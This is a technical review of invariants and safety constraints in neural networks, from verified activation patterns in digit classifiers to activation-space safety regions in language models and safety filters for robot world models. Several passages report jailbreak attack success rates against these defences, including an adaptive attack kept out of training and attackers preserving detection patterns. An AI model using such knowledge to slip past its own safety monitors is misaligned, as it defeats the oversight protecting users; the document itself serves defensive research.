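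Geng and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 1 from the test set. The nearest 1 in the training set differs from it by about 0.53 in at least one pixel, but a change of only 0.2 per pixel makes the network classify that training image as an 8. A true neighbourhood specification around the training image must therefore be smaller than 0.2, so it can't include the test image, however good the solver is. They report that such neighbourhoods around the training images cover none of the test images.

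Two images of the digit 1 can differ greatly in their pixels and still turn on mostly the same neurons. Geng and colleagues therefore mine one pattern per class, across all the hidden layers. The pattern marks a neuron as on if at least a fraction δ of the class's training images turn it on, and as off if at most 1 − δ of them do. All other neurons can be either on or off.

Counting over only the first layer of the toy network shows the effect of δ. All three class 1 inputs turn p on, and one of them turns q on. With δ = 1 the pattern is "p on", which fails as a rule for class 1. The counting method produces this pattern even when (4, 3) is in the data, because it uses only class 1 inputs. With δ = 0.65 the pattern becomes "p on and q off", which is a true rule but no longer covers (1, 0). Lowering δ adds conditions, which makes the rule easier to prove but reduces its coverage.

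The same trade-off appears with real digits. At δ = 1, the pattern for the digit 1 covers 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, along with 8 images of other digits. At δ = 0.99 it covers 959 images of a 1 and no images of other digits. At 0.95 it covers 456 images of a 1, and at 0.90 only 126. The 99% in a δ of 0.99 applies to each neuron separately, and different images can be exceptions for different neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of the images follow the whole pattern.

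For δ = 0.99, a solver proved that the network gives the label 1 to every input that follows the pattern for 1. This result is much stronger than a proof about neighbourhoods because it covers 84% of the test images of a 1 without referring to any particular image. The 84% applies only to 1, the digit with the best coverage, though the paper's abstract gives it as a figure for the whole dataset. Over all ten digits, the patterns at δ = 0.99 cover 78% of the test images.

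The proof doesn't extend to all ten digits either. For other digits, the paper reports a weaker check of whether the network correctly labels every image that follows the pattern and is within ε of a reference image. With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.3, six of seven reference images passed, although an attack that didn't require the pattern had already found misclassified images near all seven. The one that failed was an image of a 9. The solver found an image within 0.3 of it that follows the pattern for 9 but that the network classifies as a 4, which also refutes the rule for 9 as a whole.

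Geng and colleagues also checked whether an input could follow the patterns of two digits at once. At δ = 1 they could construct such an input for any pair of digits, but at δ = 0.99 they proved that none exists. The proof is easy when one pattern marks a neuron on and the other marks it off, and they used the solver for the other pairs.

These proofs concern only the label that the network gives an image following the pattern for 1, not whether the image really shows a 1. At δ = 0.99, 24 test images follow the pattern for a digit other than their official label, and Geng and colleagues attribute such cases to ambiguous or mislabeled images.

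### Removing conditions that the proof doesn't need

A pattern mined by counting includes every neuron that is consistent enough, whether or not the proof depends on it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) frees as many neurons as possible while keeping the pattern verifiable by a solver. Its Coarsen algorithm resembles the greedy relaxation above but starts from a class pattern instead of a single input. It frees one neuron at a time, calls the solver, and restores the neuron if the proof fails.

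This takes one solver call per neuron. StochCoarsen and OptAdvPrune are faster. StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at once and keeps the smaller pattern if the solver accepts it. OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the network misclassify them. A valid pattern must exclude every such input, so it must constrain at least one neuron whose state in the adversarial example differs from its state in the pattern. In the toy network, (4, 3) differs from "p on and q off" only at q, so q has to stay. When several neurons differ, OptAdvPrune keeps them all.

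For the digit 0, with δ = 0.99, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Neurons constrained | Solver calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting alone | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Coarsen removed over a third of the conditions and brought coverage close to 99%. The exact gain is uncertain because the two papers give different figures for the original pattern's coverage. The earlier one implies that it covers 79% of the test images of a 0, and for the digit 1 the figures are 84% and 70%. Whether the final pattern is minimal also depends on the solver's time limit. If a call takes more than five minutes, the algorithm keeps the neuron, even though the proof may not need it.

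The coverage column shows the share of images a pattern covers, not the share with a proven label. The 2024 paper accepts a pattern as a specification if it passes either the check over all inputs or the weaker check inside a neighbourhood. A pattern that passes only the weaker check may cover 99% of the images in a class but guarantee the label only near the reference image.

The solver can't check the patterns for VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, so Geng and colleagues used OptAdvPrune to estimate patterns over 8,192 of the classifier's neurons. They took images that followed the pattern for their class and generated 100 adversarial versions of each with two standard attacks. The patterns rejected all of the adversarial versions. This is encouraging evidence that the patterns could help detect attacks, but those attacks are designed to change the network's answer, and an attacker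 who knew the pattern could try to preserve it as well.

### Invariants that describe the inputs

Using an unverified pattern as an alarm is similar to the earlier approach in *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which also used the word "invariant". *NIC* was designed to detect adversarial examples while a network is running. It learns what the network's activations usually look like on benign inputs, meaning unaltered ones that the network classifies correctly, and flags inputs that don't fit.

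NIC learns value invariants, which describe the usual distribution of one layer's activations, and provenance invariants, which describe how the active neurons in one layer usually lead to those in the next. Modelling provenance directly would be impractical because one of the tested layers has 802,816 neurons. NIC instead trains a small classifier on each layer to predict the final label, and records which pairs of predictions normally occur in neighbouring layers. The classifier on an early layer might predict "bat" and the next one "bird", since both animals have wings, but "dog" followed by "bird" would be suspicious. For each invariant, a statistical model estimates the probability that a new input belongs with the benign ones, and NIC combines these probabilities into one decision.

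A violation shows that an input is unusual, but the network may still have classified it correctly. If the benign data were the toy samples without (4, 3), NIC might flag that input because its q value of 7 is far from the earlier values of 0 and 1, whether or not class 2 was the right answer. Changing the benign data changes NIC's invariants even if the network stays the same, whereas "p on and q off implies class 1" is true of the toy network whatever the data. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction, describing NIC's invariants as properties of a given set of inputs and their own as properties of the network.

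The class patterns fall between the two. Counting describes typical members of a class, much as NIC does, and the resulting pattern becomes a claim about the network only when someone submits it to a solver.

NIC can be useful without a proof. Ma and colleagues report that it detected over 90% of adversarial examples from each of 11 attacks. The false alarm rate was below 4% in most tests and below 15% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also built an attack with full knowledge of the detector. NIC did not rule out this attack, but on handwritten digits the attack needed changes 1.4 times as large on average and took 1,200 times as long to construct its examples.

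## Safe regions in the representation space of language models

A solver could prove some of the on/off rules above because the networks were small. No solver can do that for a language model with billions of weights, and an on/off pattern has no stated connection to weapons or privacy. Language model researchers therefore start from texts labeled safe or unsafe. They record one layer's activations on each text and look for a region of representation space that contains the activations from safe texts and excludes those from unsafe texts. The candidate invariant is that the activations stay inside this region. Software can check this at every token (a word or piece of a word) and edit the activations when they leave the region.

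### A region with flat sides

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, call their version of the region the Safety Polytope. A polytope is a convex shape with flat sides, or facets. Each facet lies on the boundary of a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. If f is a vector of features, facet k has a direction φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and the safe region is the set of points where

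φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Suppose there are only two features, x and y, and two facets, x ≤ 2 and y − x ≤ 1. The point (1, 1) satisfies both conditions, so it is inside the safe region. The point (3, 2) is outside because it breaks the first condition by 1, and (1, 4) is outside because it breaks the second by 2.

The polytope shape comes from work on decision-making under constraints. If harm is a weighted sum of features with a fixed limit, and two behaviours both stay under the limit, any mixture of them does too. A region made up of known safe behaviours and all their mixtures would therefore contain nothing unsafe. Chen and colleagues couldn't compute such a region because the standard algorithm takes time that grows as N to the power d/2 for N examples in d dimensions, and activations in their two larger models have 4,096 dimensions. They instead trained a classifier with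 a polytope-shaped boundary, which doesn't guarantee that everything inside is safe because its region can extend well beyond the safe examples.

The features come from a "concept encoder", a linear layer followed by ReLU that turns each activation vector h into 16,384 features. It resembles the first half of a sparse autoencoder, but nothing requires its features to preserve enough information to reconstruct h. Training adjusts the encoder and the facets together to reduce the loss

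Σ(safe) Σₖ [κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ]₊ + Σ(unsafe) [κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z]₊ + penalties,

where [a]₊ is ReLU(a). The first term is zero only if every safe example is inside every facet by at least a margin κ. The second is zero only if every unsafe example is outside one assigned facet, z, by the same margin. The penalties keep most features near zero and the facet weights small.

With κ = 0.5, a safe example at (1, 1) adds nothing to the first two terms, because it is inside both boundaries by 1. An unsafe example at (1, 1.5) is also inside. If it is assigned to the second facet, it adds 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1, and training shifts the boundary or the features to push it out. Each unsafe example is first assigned to the facet it violates most, and a random procedure then spreads the examples more evenly across facets, but many facets were still rarely used.

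### Moving an activation back inside

During generation, the software tests the activation at one layer before the model produces each token. If the activation is outside the safe region, the ideal edit replaces it with the nearest point inside, and the remaining layers use the edited activation. Chen and colleagues measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. If we ignore the encoder, (3, 2) moves to (2, 2). The point (3, 4) breaks only the first condition, but reducing x to 2 gives (2, 4), which breaks the second. The nearest point that satisfies both is (2, 3).

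The method approximates this edit with 100 small steps that reduce a weighted sum of the distance moved and the remaining violation. In the example, moving (3, 2) to the boundary adds a distance of 1 and removes a violation of 1, so if the weight on violations is less than 1, the sum is smallest when the activation stays outside the safe region. The study tested three open language models, with weights of 4 for Llama2-7B, 0.25 for Ministral-8B and 10 for Qwen2-1.5B. These weights aren't directly comparable with the one in the example because the encoder changes the scale. The procedure stops after 100 steps even if the activation is still outside.

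The formula for this sum also rewards moving deeper inside facets that the activation already satisfies. For Qwen2-1.5B, that reward has 500 times the weight of the penalty for violations, so the result may be far from the nearest safe point.

### How well the polytope works

Chen and colleagues compared the polytope with an ordinary neural classifier of the same size, using the models' responses to adversarial prompts, and then steered the models with each. In the table, attack success is the share of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful response, averaged over nine attack methods. The last column averages the paper's separate figures for those methods.

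| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, polytope steering | Attack success, classifier steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 12.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 55.8% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% |

The ordinary classifier was better at recognising unsafe activations but worse at correcting them, so classification accuracy isn't a reliable way to choose which candidate region to enforce.

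The Qwen2-1.5B average includes eight attack methods that succeeded about 0.8% of the time after steering and a ninth that succeeded on every prompt with or without steering. Chen and colleagues had kept the ninth out of the training data.

Steering barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Ministral-8B's score, for example, fell from 63.4% to 63.3%. When the same polytope was used only to detect unsafe output, and each flagged token was replaced with "Sorry", the score fell to 28.5%, close to guessing. The polytope evidently flagged many harmless exam answers, which steering edited with little effect on the score. Under many attacks, however, steering made Ministral-8B's output incoherent. Incoherent output isn't harmful, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model refused sensibly.

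The labels are also coarse. Every token in an unsafe response counted as unsafe, including ordinary words that would be harmless elsewhere. This can be reasonable, because a token's activation also carries information about the prompt and the preceding words. But it means the boundary doesn't mark the point at which a response becomes dangerous.

### What the facets stand for

Chen and colleagues trained a polytope with 50 facets on BeaverTails, a dataset of 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in 14 harm categories, without using the category labels. They then measured how much information each facet's violations gave about each category. Without the concept encoder, one facet scored above 0.93 out of 1 for eight categories. With the encoder, facets that scored high more often did so for only one category. They also hid words in texts about child abuse and found similar results, with one facet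 responding most to kidnapping and another to bullying.

These scores are relative because the analysis divides each category's scores by the highest one. Every category therefore has a facet that scores 1, even if that facet reveals little.

A single half-space also classified nearly as well as the full polytope. On all the BeaverTails data, its accuracy was between 79.5% and 81.2% on the three models, compared with 80.3% to 82.2% for the polytope. Extra facets helped more with defence, which improved up to about 20 facets for Llama2-7B and 30 for the other two models. The facets may therefore be useful for steering even if they don't correspond to 20 or 30 separate concepts of harm.

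### Two planes from a sparse autoencoder

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) argue that two planes are enough for most kinds of harm. They train a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category and replace the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder. They sort each category's unsafe examples into groups with similar features and start with one plane per group. The group's average direction gives the plane's initial φ, and the member that extends least far in that direction gives its initial ξ. Training then adjusts the planes and the autoencoder together.

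On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure chose two planes for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. It chose three planes for another category, and the last has no reported result.

Uehara and colleagues call two the "optimal" number of planes. Their procedure chooses the number by silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups separate, rather than by accuracy. The score is defined only for two or more groups, so even a category that needed only one plane would get at least two.

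The autoencoder may not be why two planes work. Uehara and colleagues write that they have no results from random starting directions on Qwen3.5-9B for comparison. But when choosing a layer, they trained polytopes with two randomly initialized planes on the same model. Those polytopes averaged 97.2% accuracy at the layer used for almost all the later tests, compared with 97.0% for the 13 reported autoencoder results.

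On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, two randomly started planes averaged 89.0% accuracy at the last layer tested, and the autoencoder method averaged 86.8%. The autoencoder method chose two planes for 10 of the 14 categories at this layer. It was less accurate than the best random-start polytope, which could have up to 25 planes, in nine categories. The largest gap was for child abuse, where the autoencoder method reached 83.3% and the best random-start polytope reached 93.1%.

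They also compared the autoencoder's starting directions with directions obtained by grouping the raw activations. For polytopes on Qwen3.5-9B, the autoencoder did better in eight of the 12 categories that were not tied, with a reported p-value of 0.11. The usual one-sided sign test on eight wins out of 12 gives about 0.19, and neither value is significant.

The autoencoder did help when cones replaced the planes, improving the results in 12 of 13 categories. A cone marks a point as unsafe only if the line from the cone's tip to the point is within a certain angle of the cone's axis. Suppose we replace the condition x ≤ 2 in the example with a cone that has its tip at (2, 0), its axis along the x direction and an angle of 45°. The point (4, 1) is still unsafe because its angle is about 27°, but (3, 2) becomes safe because its angle is about 63°. With an angle of 90°, the cone is the original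 half-space.

Cones depend on their starting direction because the axis determines which points they enclose, whereas training can rotate a plane fairly freely. Using cones brought little practical gain. In 11 of the 12 categories with results for both shapes, the cone's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the polytope's. The best training schedule produced a cone with an angle of 87°, which is almost flat.

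All these accuracies come from held-out BeaverTails examples, and activation classifiers can fail on data from other sources. Uehara and colleagues tested a polytope as a filter for Qwen2-1.5B on 482 prompts. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. They did not test steering. Even if two planes are enough to describe a category, the autoencoder's features may not belong to the model.

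### Exact projection and barrier functions

With a simpler region, software can put an activation exactly where it should be. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a linear probe on each controlled layer to predict a score for the text, such as its toxicity. The user chooses the highest acceptable score, which sets a limit c on W · h, where W is the probe's weight vector. If W · h is above c, the software adds

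θ = ((c − W · h) / ‖W‖²) W.

The edited activation lies exactly on the boundary because W · W = ‖W‖², which gives W · (h + θ) = W · h + (c − W · h) = c. θ is also the smallest edit that works. For the condition x ≤ 2, W is (1, 0) and c is 2, so (3, 2) moves to (2, 2). The formula handles only one probe direction at a time. Applying it to the first condition at (3, 4) gives (2, 4), which breaks the second condition.

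Cheng and Amo Alonso call this "control", as opposed to steering, which doesn't guarantee where the activations end up.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a different tool from control theory, the barrier function, which engineers use to keep robots within safe limits. A barrier function b is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The controller keeps b's rate of change at or above −αb, where α is a positive constant. Inside the region, the state may approach the boundary but must slow down as b approaches zero. Outside, b must increase. If a system obeys this rule continuously, a state that starts inside never leaves, so the region is an invariant in the original sense.

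Tran and colleagues use small neural networks as the barriers, so the boundary of the safe region can be curved. They treat the change in a layer's activations from one token to the next as movement. When an activation is outside the safe region, they replace the latest movement with the closest one that satisfies the rule. Several barriers can be combined into one smooth function that is positive only if every barrier is positive.

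The rule constrains the activation's movement, not its final position, so it can leave an activation outside the safe region. With b = 2 − x and α = 0.01, the setting in the main tests, if the activation moves from (1, 1) to (3, 2), b is −1 and the rule requires x to fall by at least 0.01 from its previous value. The closest permitted movement is −0.01 in x and 1 in y, which takes the activation to (0.99, 2), well inside the region. But if the previous activation was (4, 1), x has already fallen by 1, which satisfies the rule, so the activation stays at (3, 2), outside the region.

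The theorem in *BarrierSteer* covers only a small step. It also assumes that the activation moves as this approximation describes, but a real language model recomputes its activations after choosing a new token. The software makes no edit while the activation is inside the safe region, so the next token can move it back out.

The method worked well against the nine attacks used for training, whose average success rate was at most 1.3% on each of four models. The success rate of an adaptive attack kept out of training ranged from 1.6% on Llama2-7B to 53% on Gemma-2-9B. Raising α to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut adaptive attack success from 24.8% to 2.7%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55.7% to 37.8%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 29% to 77%. Even at the main setting, the model's score on a set of math word problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

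Tran and colleagues also tested the Safety Polytope and got much weaker results than Chen and colleagues had. With the polytope, average attack success was 23.9% on Ministral-8B and 6.9% on Llama2-7B, slightly above the 6.1% for Llama2-7B with no defence. The two studies used different training data, and each tested its own method against rivals, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

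In one experiment, they trained a separate barrier for each of 14 risk categories and tested each barrier on prompts from all 14. On average, a single barrier reduced the rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7%. A barrier trained on copyright examples may therefore be detecting harmful responses in general rather than copyright violations specifically.

### What the constraint is true of

When activations are not edited, the claim that safe texts keep them inside the polytope describes a regularity in the data, and the classification errors show that it has exceptions. Chen and colleagues give a bound on how many examples are needed to learn a polytope to a given accuracy, but they assume that some polytope separates safe and unsafe examples perfectly. Test accuracies of 84% to 91% give little reason to believe that assumption.

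After exact projection, the probe's score at a controlled layer is within the limit on every input, apart from rounding error. An attacker can't write a prompt that breaks this condition, because the software enforces it whatever activation the prompt produces. The 100-step procedure and the barrier method don't guarantee this, since both can leave an activation outside the limit. Adding a final check that stopped the model in such cases would guarantee it, but would cause more refusals.

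None of these methods proves anything about the generated text. An unsafe response may already have activations inside the region, and the later layers can still turn an edited activation into harmful text. Cheng and Amo Alonso treat the step from activations to text as a hypothesis to test and say that proving it would require rigid assumptions. Their probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment, so the text can still be toxic or have the wrong sentiment even if the probe's score always stays within its limit. Tran and colleagues also state that their guarantees cover the model's representations and not the text it generates.

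People can prove guarantees about generated text when the condition is simple enough. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) handles conditions that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine that reads tokens one at a time and has a fixed number of states. At the final step, the method gives zero probability to any token that would make the finished text break the condition. As long as some permitted token always has a positive probability, every text it returns satisfies the condition, even if the method's other estimates are wrong. An automaton can rule out a listed phrase, but not weapon instructions in general.

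## Invariants that hold from one step to the next

A rule such as "p on and q off implies class 1" covers one pass through a network. That is enough for an image classifier, which handles each image separately, but many systems carry something over from one step to the next. A recurrent network stores numbers, called its hidden state, and reuses them with the next input. A controller that steers a robot changes the position it must steer from next. In these systems, a rule can be true of every pass and still stop applying after a few steps, because nothing ensures that its precondition will hold again.

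### A network with one memory

The smallest recurrent network has a hidden state of one number, h, which starts at 0. At each step the network receives an input x between 0 and 1 and replaces h with ReLU(0.5h + x). Suppose the safety property is that h never exceeds 2.5.

The rule "if h ≤ 1.5 before a step, then h ≤ 2.5 after it" is true because h can rise to at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75. But if x is 1 at every step, h takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so from the third step on, h is above 1.5 and the rule no longer applies.

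A miner that records these four steps and takes the largest value as a bound would propose "h ≤ 1.875". The fifth step violates this bound, because 0.5 × 1.875 + 1 = 1.9375. After n steps h equals 2 − 2/2ⁿ, which increases with n, so however long the recording is, the next step exceeds its largest value.

The bound "h ≤ 2" is inductive. It holds at the start, and if h is at most 2 before a step, it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 afterwards. It therefore proves that h never exceeds 2.5. By the same calculation, a bound c is inductive whenever 0.5c + 1 ≤ c, that is, whenever c is at least 2. In this small network, "h ≤ 2.5" would therefore also have passed the check by itself. This miner would propose only bounds below 2, and none of those can pass.

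### Bounds that grow with time

The direct way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it, which means making a copy of the network for each step and joining the copies into one large feed-forward network. A solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so unrolling works only for small networks and short sequences. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, keep a single copy instead. They turn each memory unit, which stores a neuron's value until the next step, into an ordinary input, and they add another input for the step number t. An invariant then limits the values that the memory inputs can take:

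α₁(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α₂(t − 1),

where m is the stored value at the start of step t, and α₁ and α₂ are slopes that the method has to find. The bounds depend on time because some units accumulate. In the paper's toy network, a neuron adds each new input, which can be as large as 3, to its old value. No constant bound on that neuron holds forever, but m ≤ 3(t − 1) holds at every step.

The solver checks whether the bounds still hold after a step, and whether the safety property holds for every memory value within them. For a network with one memory unit, a binary search finds the upper slope. If the bound no longer holds after a step, it is too tight and the search raises the slope. If it still holds but doesn't imply the safety property, the search lowers the slope.

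For the one-memory network above, the smallest slope that works is 1, because h can reach 1 on the first step. The invariant is then m ≤ t − 1, which proves h ≤ 2.5 for the first four steps. At step five it allows m = 4, which would give h = 3. The real h never reaches 2, but this template can't express a constant bound such as "h ≤ 2", so the method fails to prove a true property.

When a layer has several memory units, their bounds depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron adds two stored values and subtracts an input between −3 and 3. Slopes of 8 for the neuron's own memory and 0 for the other are consistent for this neuron. If the other slope has to rise to 3, the neuron can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 on the third step, above its limit of 24. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to choose all the layer's slopes together, and they check the result with the solver.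 The candidates come from the network's weights, so the method doesn't need recorded activations.

In a comparison on a small network, this approach verified a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool hit a 24-hour limit. Jacoby and colleagues then trained six networks of about 220 neurons to identify which of 20 people is speaking. They tested whether changing each input number by at most 0.01 could alter the ranking, using 2,850 queries on sequences of 2 to 20 steps. The method proved that the ranking could not change in 1,919 queries (67%). The other 931 are inconclusive, since the network might be vulnerable or the proof might need a more expressive invariant.

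With two memory units in one layer, the method proved every query at every length. With eight, it proved all 25 queries for two-step sequences, but only 5 for three-step sequences and 2 for each longer length. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline on longer sequences to the effect seen in the one-memory network, where the bounds keep growing but the stored values mostly don't. Each query compared the top-scoring speaker only with the runner-up, so a proof doesn't rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could score higher than both.

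### Guarding a controller with a simpler program

A controller's safety depends on both its weights and the physical system it controls. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) found that the network verifiers of the time couldn't handle a neural controller running indefinitely in a system with complicated dynamics, so they used the network to find a simpler controller that they could verify.

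One example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that tips over unless the controller keeps pushing it back. The state is the rod's angle η and its angular velocity ω. The method starts with a formula whose two weights are zero, simulates the pendulum under that formula, and adjusts the weights until its pushes resemble the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states. The resulting one-line program returns −12.05η − 5.87ω. The method examines only the network's outputs, not its neurons.

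The invariant is also a formula, a polynomial E in η and ω. A solver looks for coefficients such that E is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases during a step under the program. The states where E ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe ones. Requiring that E never increase is stricter than induction requires. In the one-memory network, E = h − 2 rises from −2 to −1 on the first step, so "h ≤ 2" would fail this test even though it is inductive.

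If the solver finds no such polynomial, the method tries a smaller set of starting states and writes a program for those. It then picks a starting state that the invariant doesn't cover and repeats the process until the invariants together cover all the starting states. For a pendulum that must stay within 23° of upright, this produced three formulas, each with its own invariant.

The system uses the original network's actions most of the time. Before each action, what Zhu and colleagues call a shield predicts the next state. If that state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes the program's action, which is proven to keep the system inside the invariant.

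Zhu and colleagues simulated 15 systems for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of them, the network never failed and the guard never intervened. The table shows five of the others, and the guard prevented every failure in all of them.

| System | Unsafe runs, network alone | Guard interventions | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
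| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Line of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The last two columns show that the unverified network brings the system to a steady state faster than the verified program does, in some cases by a factor of two or three, which is why someone would keep it. The guard can be overcautious. In the oscillator, 74% of its interventions prevented an unsafe decision, so about a quarter were unnecessary.

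The proof shows that the program is safe, and therefore that any controller is safe while the guard supervises it. It doesn't cover the unguarded network, which let the pendulum swing too far in 60 of 1,000 runs. The proof would still hold if a random number generator replaced the network, though the guard would then intervene constantly. The proof also assumes that the equations describing the pendulum are accurate, apart from disturbances within stated limits.

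A neural network can also serve as the invariant itself. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues verify hardware designs, such as a counter that must keep one signal on until it reaches 60 and then switch on another. They train a network to assign a number to each state of the design, and the invariant is the set of states whose number is at or below a threshold. As in ICE, a checker supplies the training data, including pairs of consecutive states.

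Giacobbe and colleagues matched the best existing tools on tasks that only required showing that something bad never happens. They were faster on 61% of the tasks that also required showing that something good eventually happens. Their method proves properties of the hardware and uses the network only as a compact way to write the condition down. It doesn't mine invariants from a model's internals, so its success is not evidence that networks trained for other purposes contain usable ones.

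### Safe sets in a learned world model

Zhu and colleagues had equations for a pendulum, but there are no good equations for some other objects, such as a bag of sweets. Robotics researchers therefore train a world model, here a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. An encoder compresses camera images into a vector called the latent state, and a second component predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) look for a safe set in this latent space.

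They first train a classifier ℓ on images that people or software have labeled. ℓ(z) is negative if latent state z shows a failure, such as sweets on the table. But a robot that has yanked the bag upwards may be unable to prevent a spill that no camera can see yet. To find such states, they define a value V by

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the largest V(z′) that any action can achieve },

where z′ is the predicted next state. If V(z) is zero or more, there is no failure now, and at least one action leads to a state where V is again zero or more. The set of such states is therefore inductive, provided that the robot takes one of those actions. The filter lets a person or another program control the robot while the predicted V stays above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest V.

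That argument requires the exact V. The latent states are too large (544 numbers in one experiment) for an exact calculation, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning inside the world model. They tested the approximation on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. With the filter, the car avoided the obstacle in 240 of 250 runs that started where a perfect controller could avoid it.

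When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error was on the cautious side, but gaps in the data can also cause the filter to miss danger. The researchers note that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model's training data must include some failures.

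Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately bad lifting program spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&Ms bag, which were stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, but the prediction component had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They write that even a perfectly computed V would only assure that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

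Later systems relax some of these limits. The original filter needs a new V for every new constraint, whereas *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid at run time with an image, and treats latent states sufficiently similar to the image's as failures. *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates how wrong the model's predictions might be by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. It then acts on the lowest V within that estimated range of error. This should help with a stiff bag, for example, which visibly moves differently from the prediction, but it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from both latent states.

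### When the latent state omits the hazard

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested such a case in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone. In those ordinary-camera trials, it took over on average while the wax was still below the limit, but its learned action left the pan on the hotplate. The world model had no reliable representation of temperature, and in one example it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

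Accuracy alone could have hidden the problem. A probe trained to detect overheating from the ordinary camera's encoding was 87% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, which weights the safe and unsafe classes equally, was only 63%. Guessing would score 50%, and the infrared encoding scored 98%.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that received only ordinary images but also had to reconstruct the infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the encoding still contained little information about temperature, so the filter could not detect when the pan was hot, and it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with an infrared camera.

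A hazard may also become visible only when it is too late to prevent. In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-only model could recognise a spill, but it had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues lowered the threshold for intervening to a level at which the filter was expected to miss about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter then let the arm spill rice in 7 of 50 trials, the same number as a filter that also used a touch sensor. With empty bottles, which were safe to pour, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

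The trade-off is unavoidable when safe and unsafe situations have the same latent state, because the filter must treat them alike. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a compressed state can lose the information needed to predict a hazard while keeping enough to reconstruct images or earn a good average reward.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) divide recorded combinations of latent state and action into cells of similar cases and calculate the overlap, the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose one cell holds 60 safe cases and no unsafe ones, a second holds 30 safe and two unsafe, and a third holds 10 safe and eight unsafe. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to avoid every recorded hazard, so it refuses at least 40%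 of the 100 safe cases. A filter that distinguishes cases within a cell can refuse fewer safe cases, but no filter can separate cases with identical latent states and actions.

They also explain that a proof in latent space applies to the real system only if it leaves a margin for errors in the predicted dynamics and another for differences between real states that share a latent state. For example, suppose that the encoder gives pans between 60°C and 75°C the same latent state, and that the safety score is 72 minus the temperature. If the proof treats them all as a pan at 65°C, it gives them a score of 7, but a pan at 75°C has a score of −3. The proof therefore needs a margin of 10 to cover the difference.

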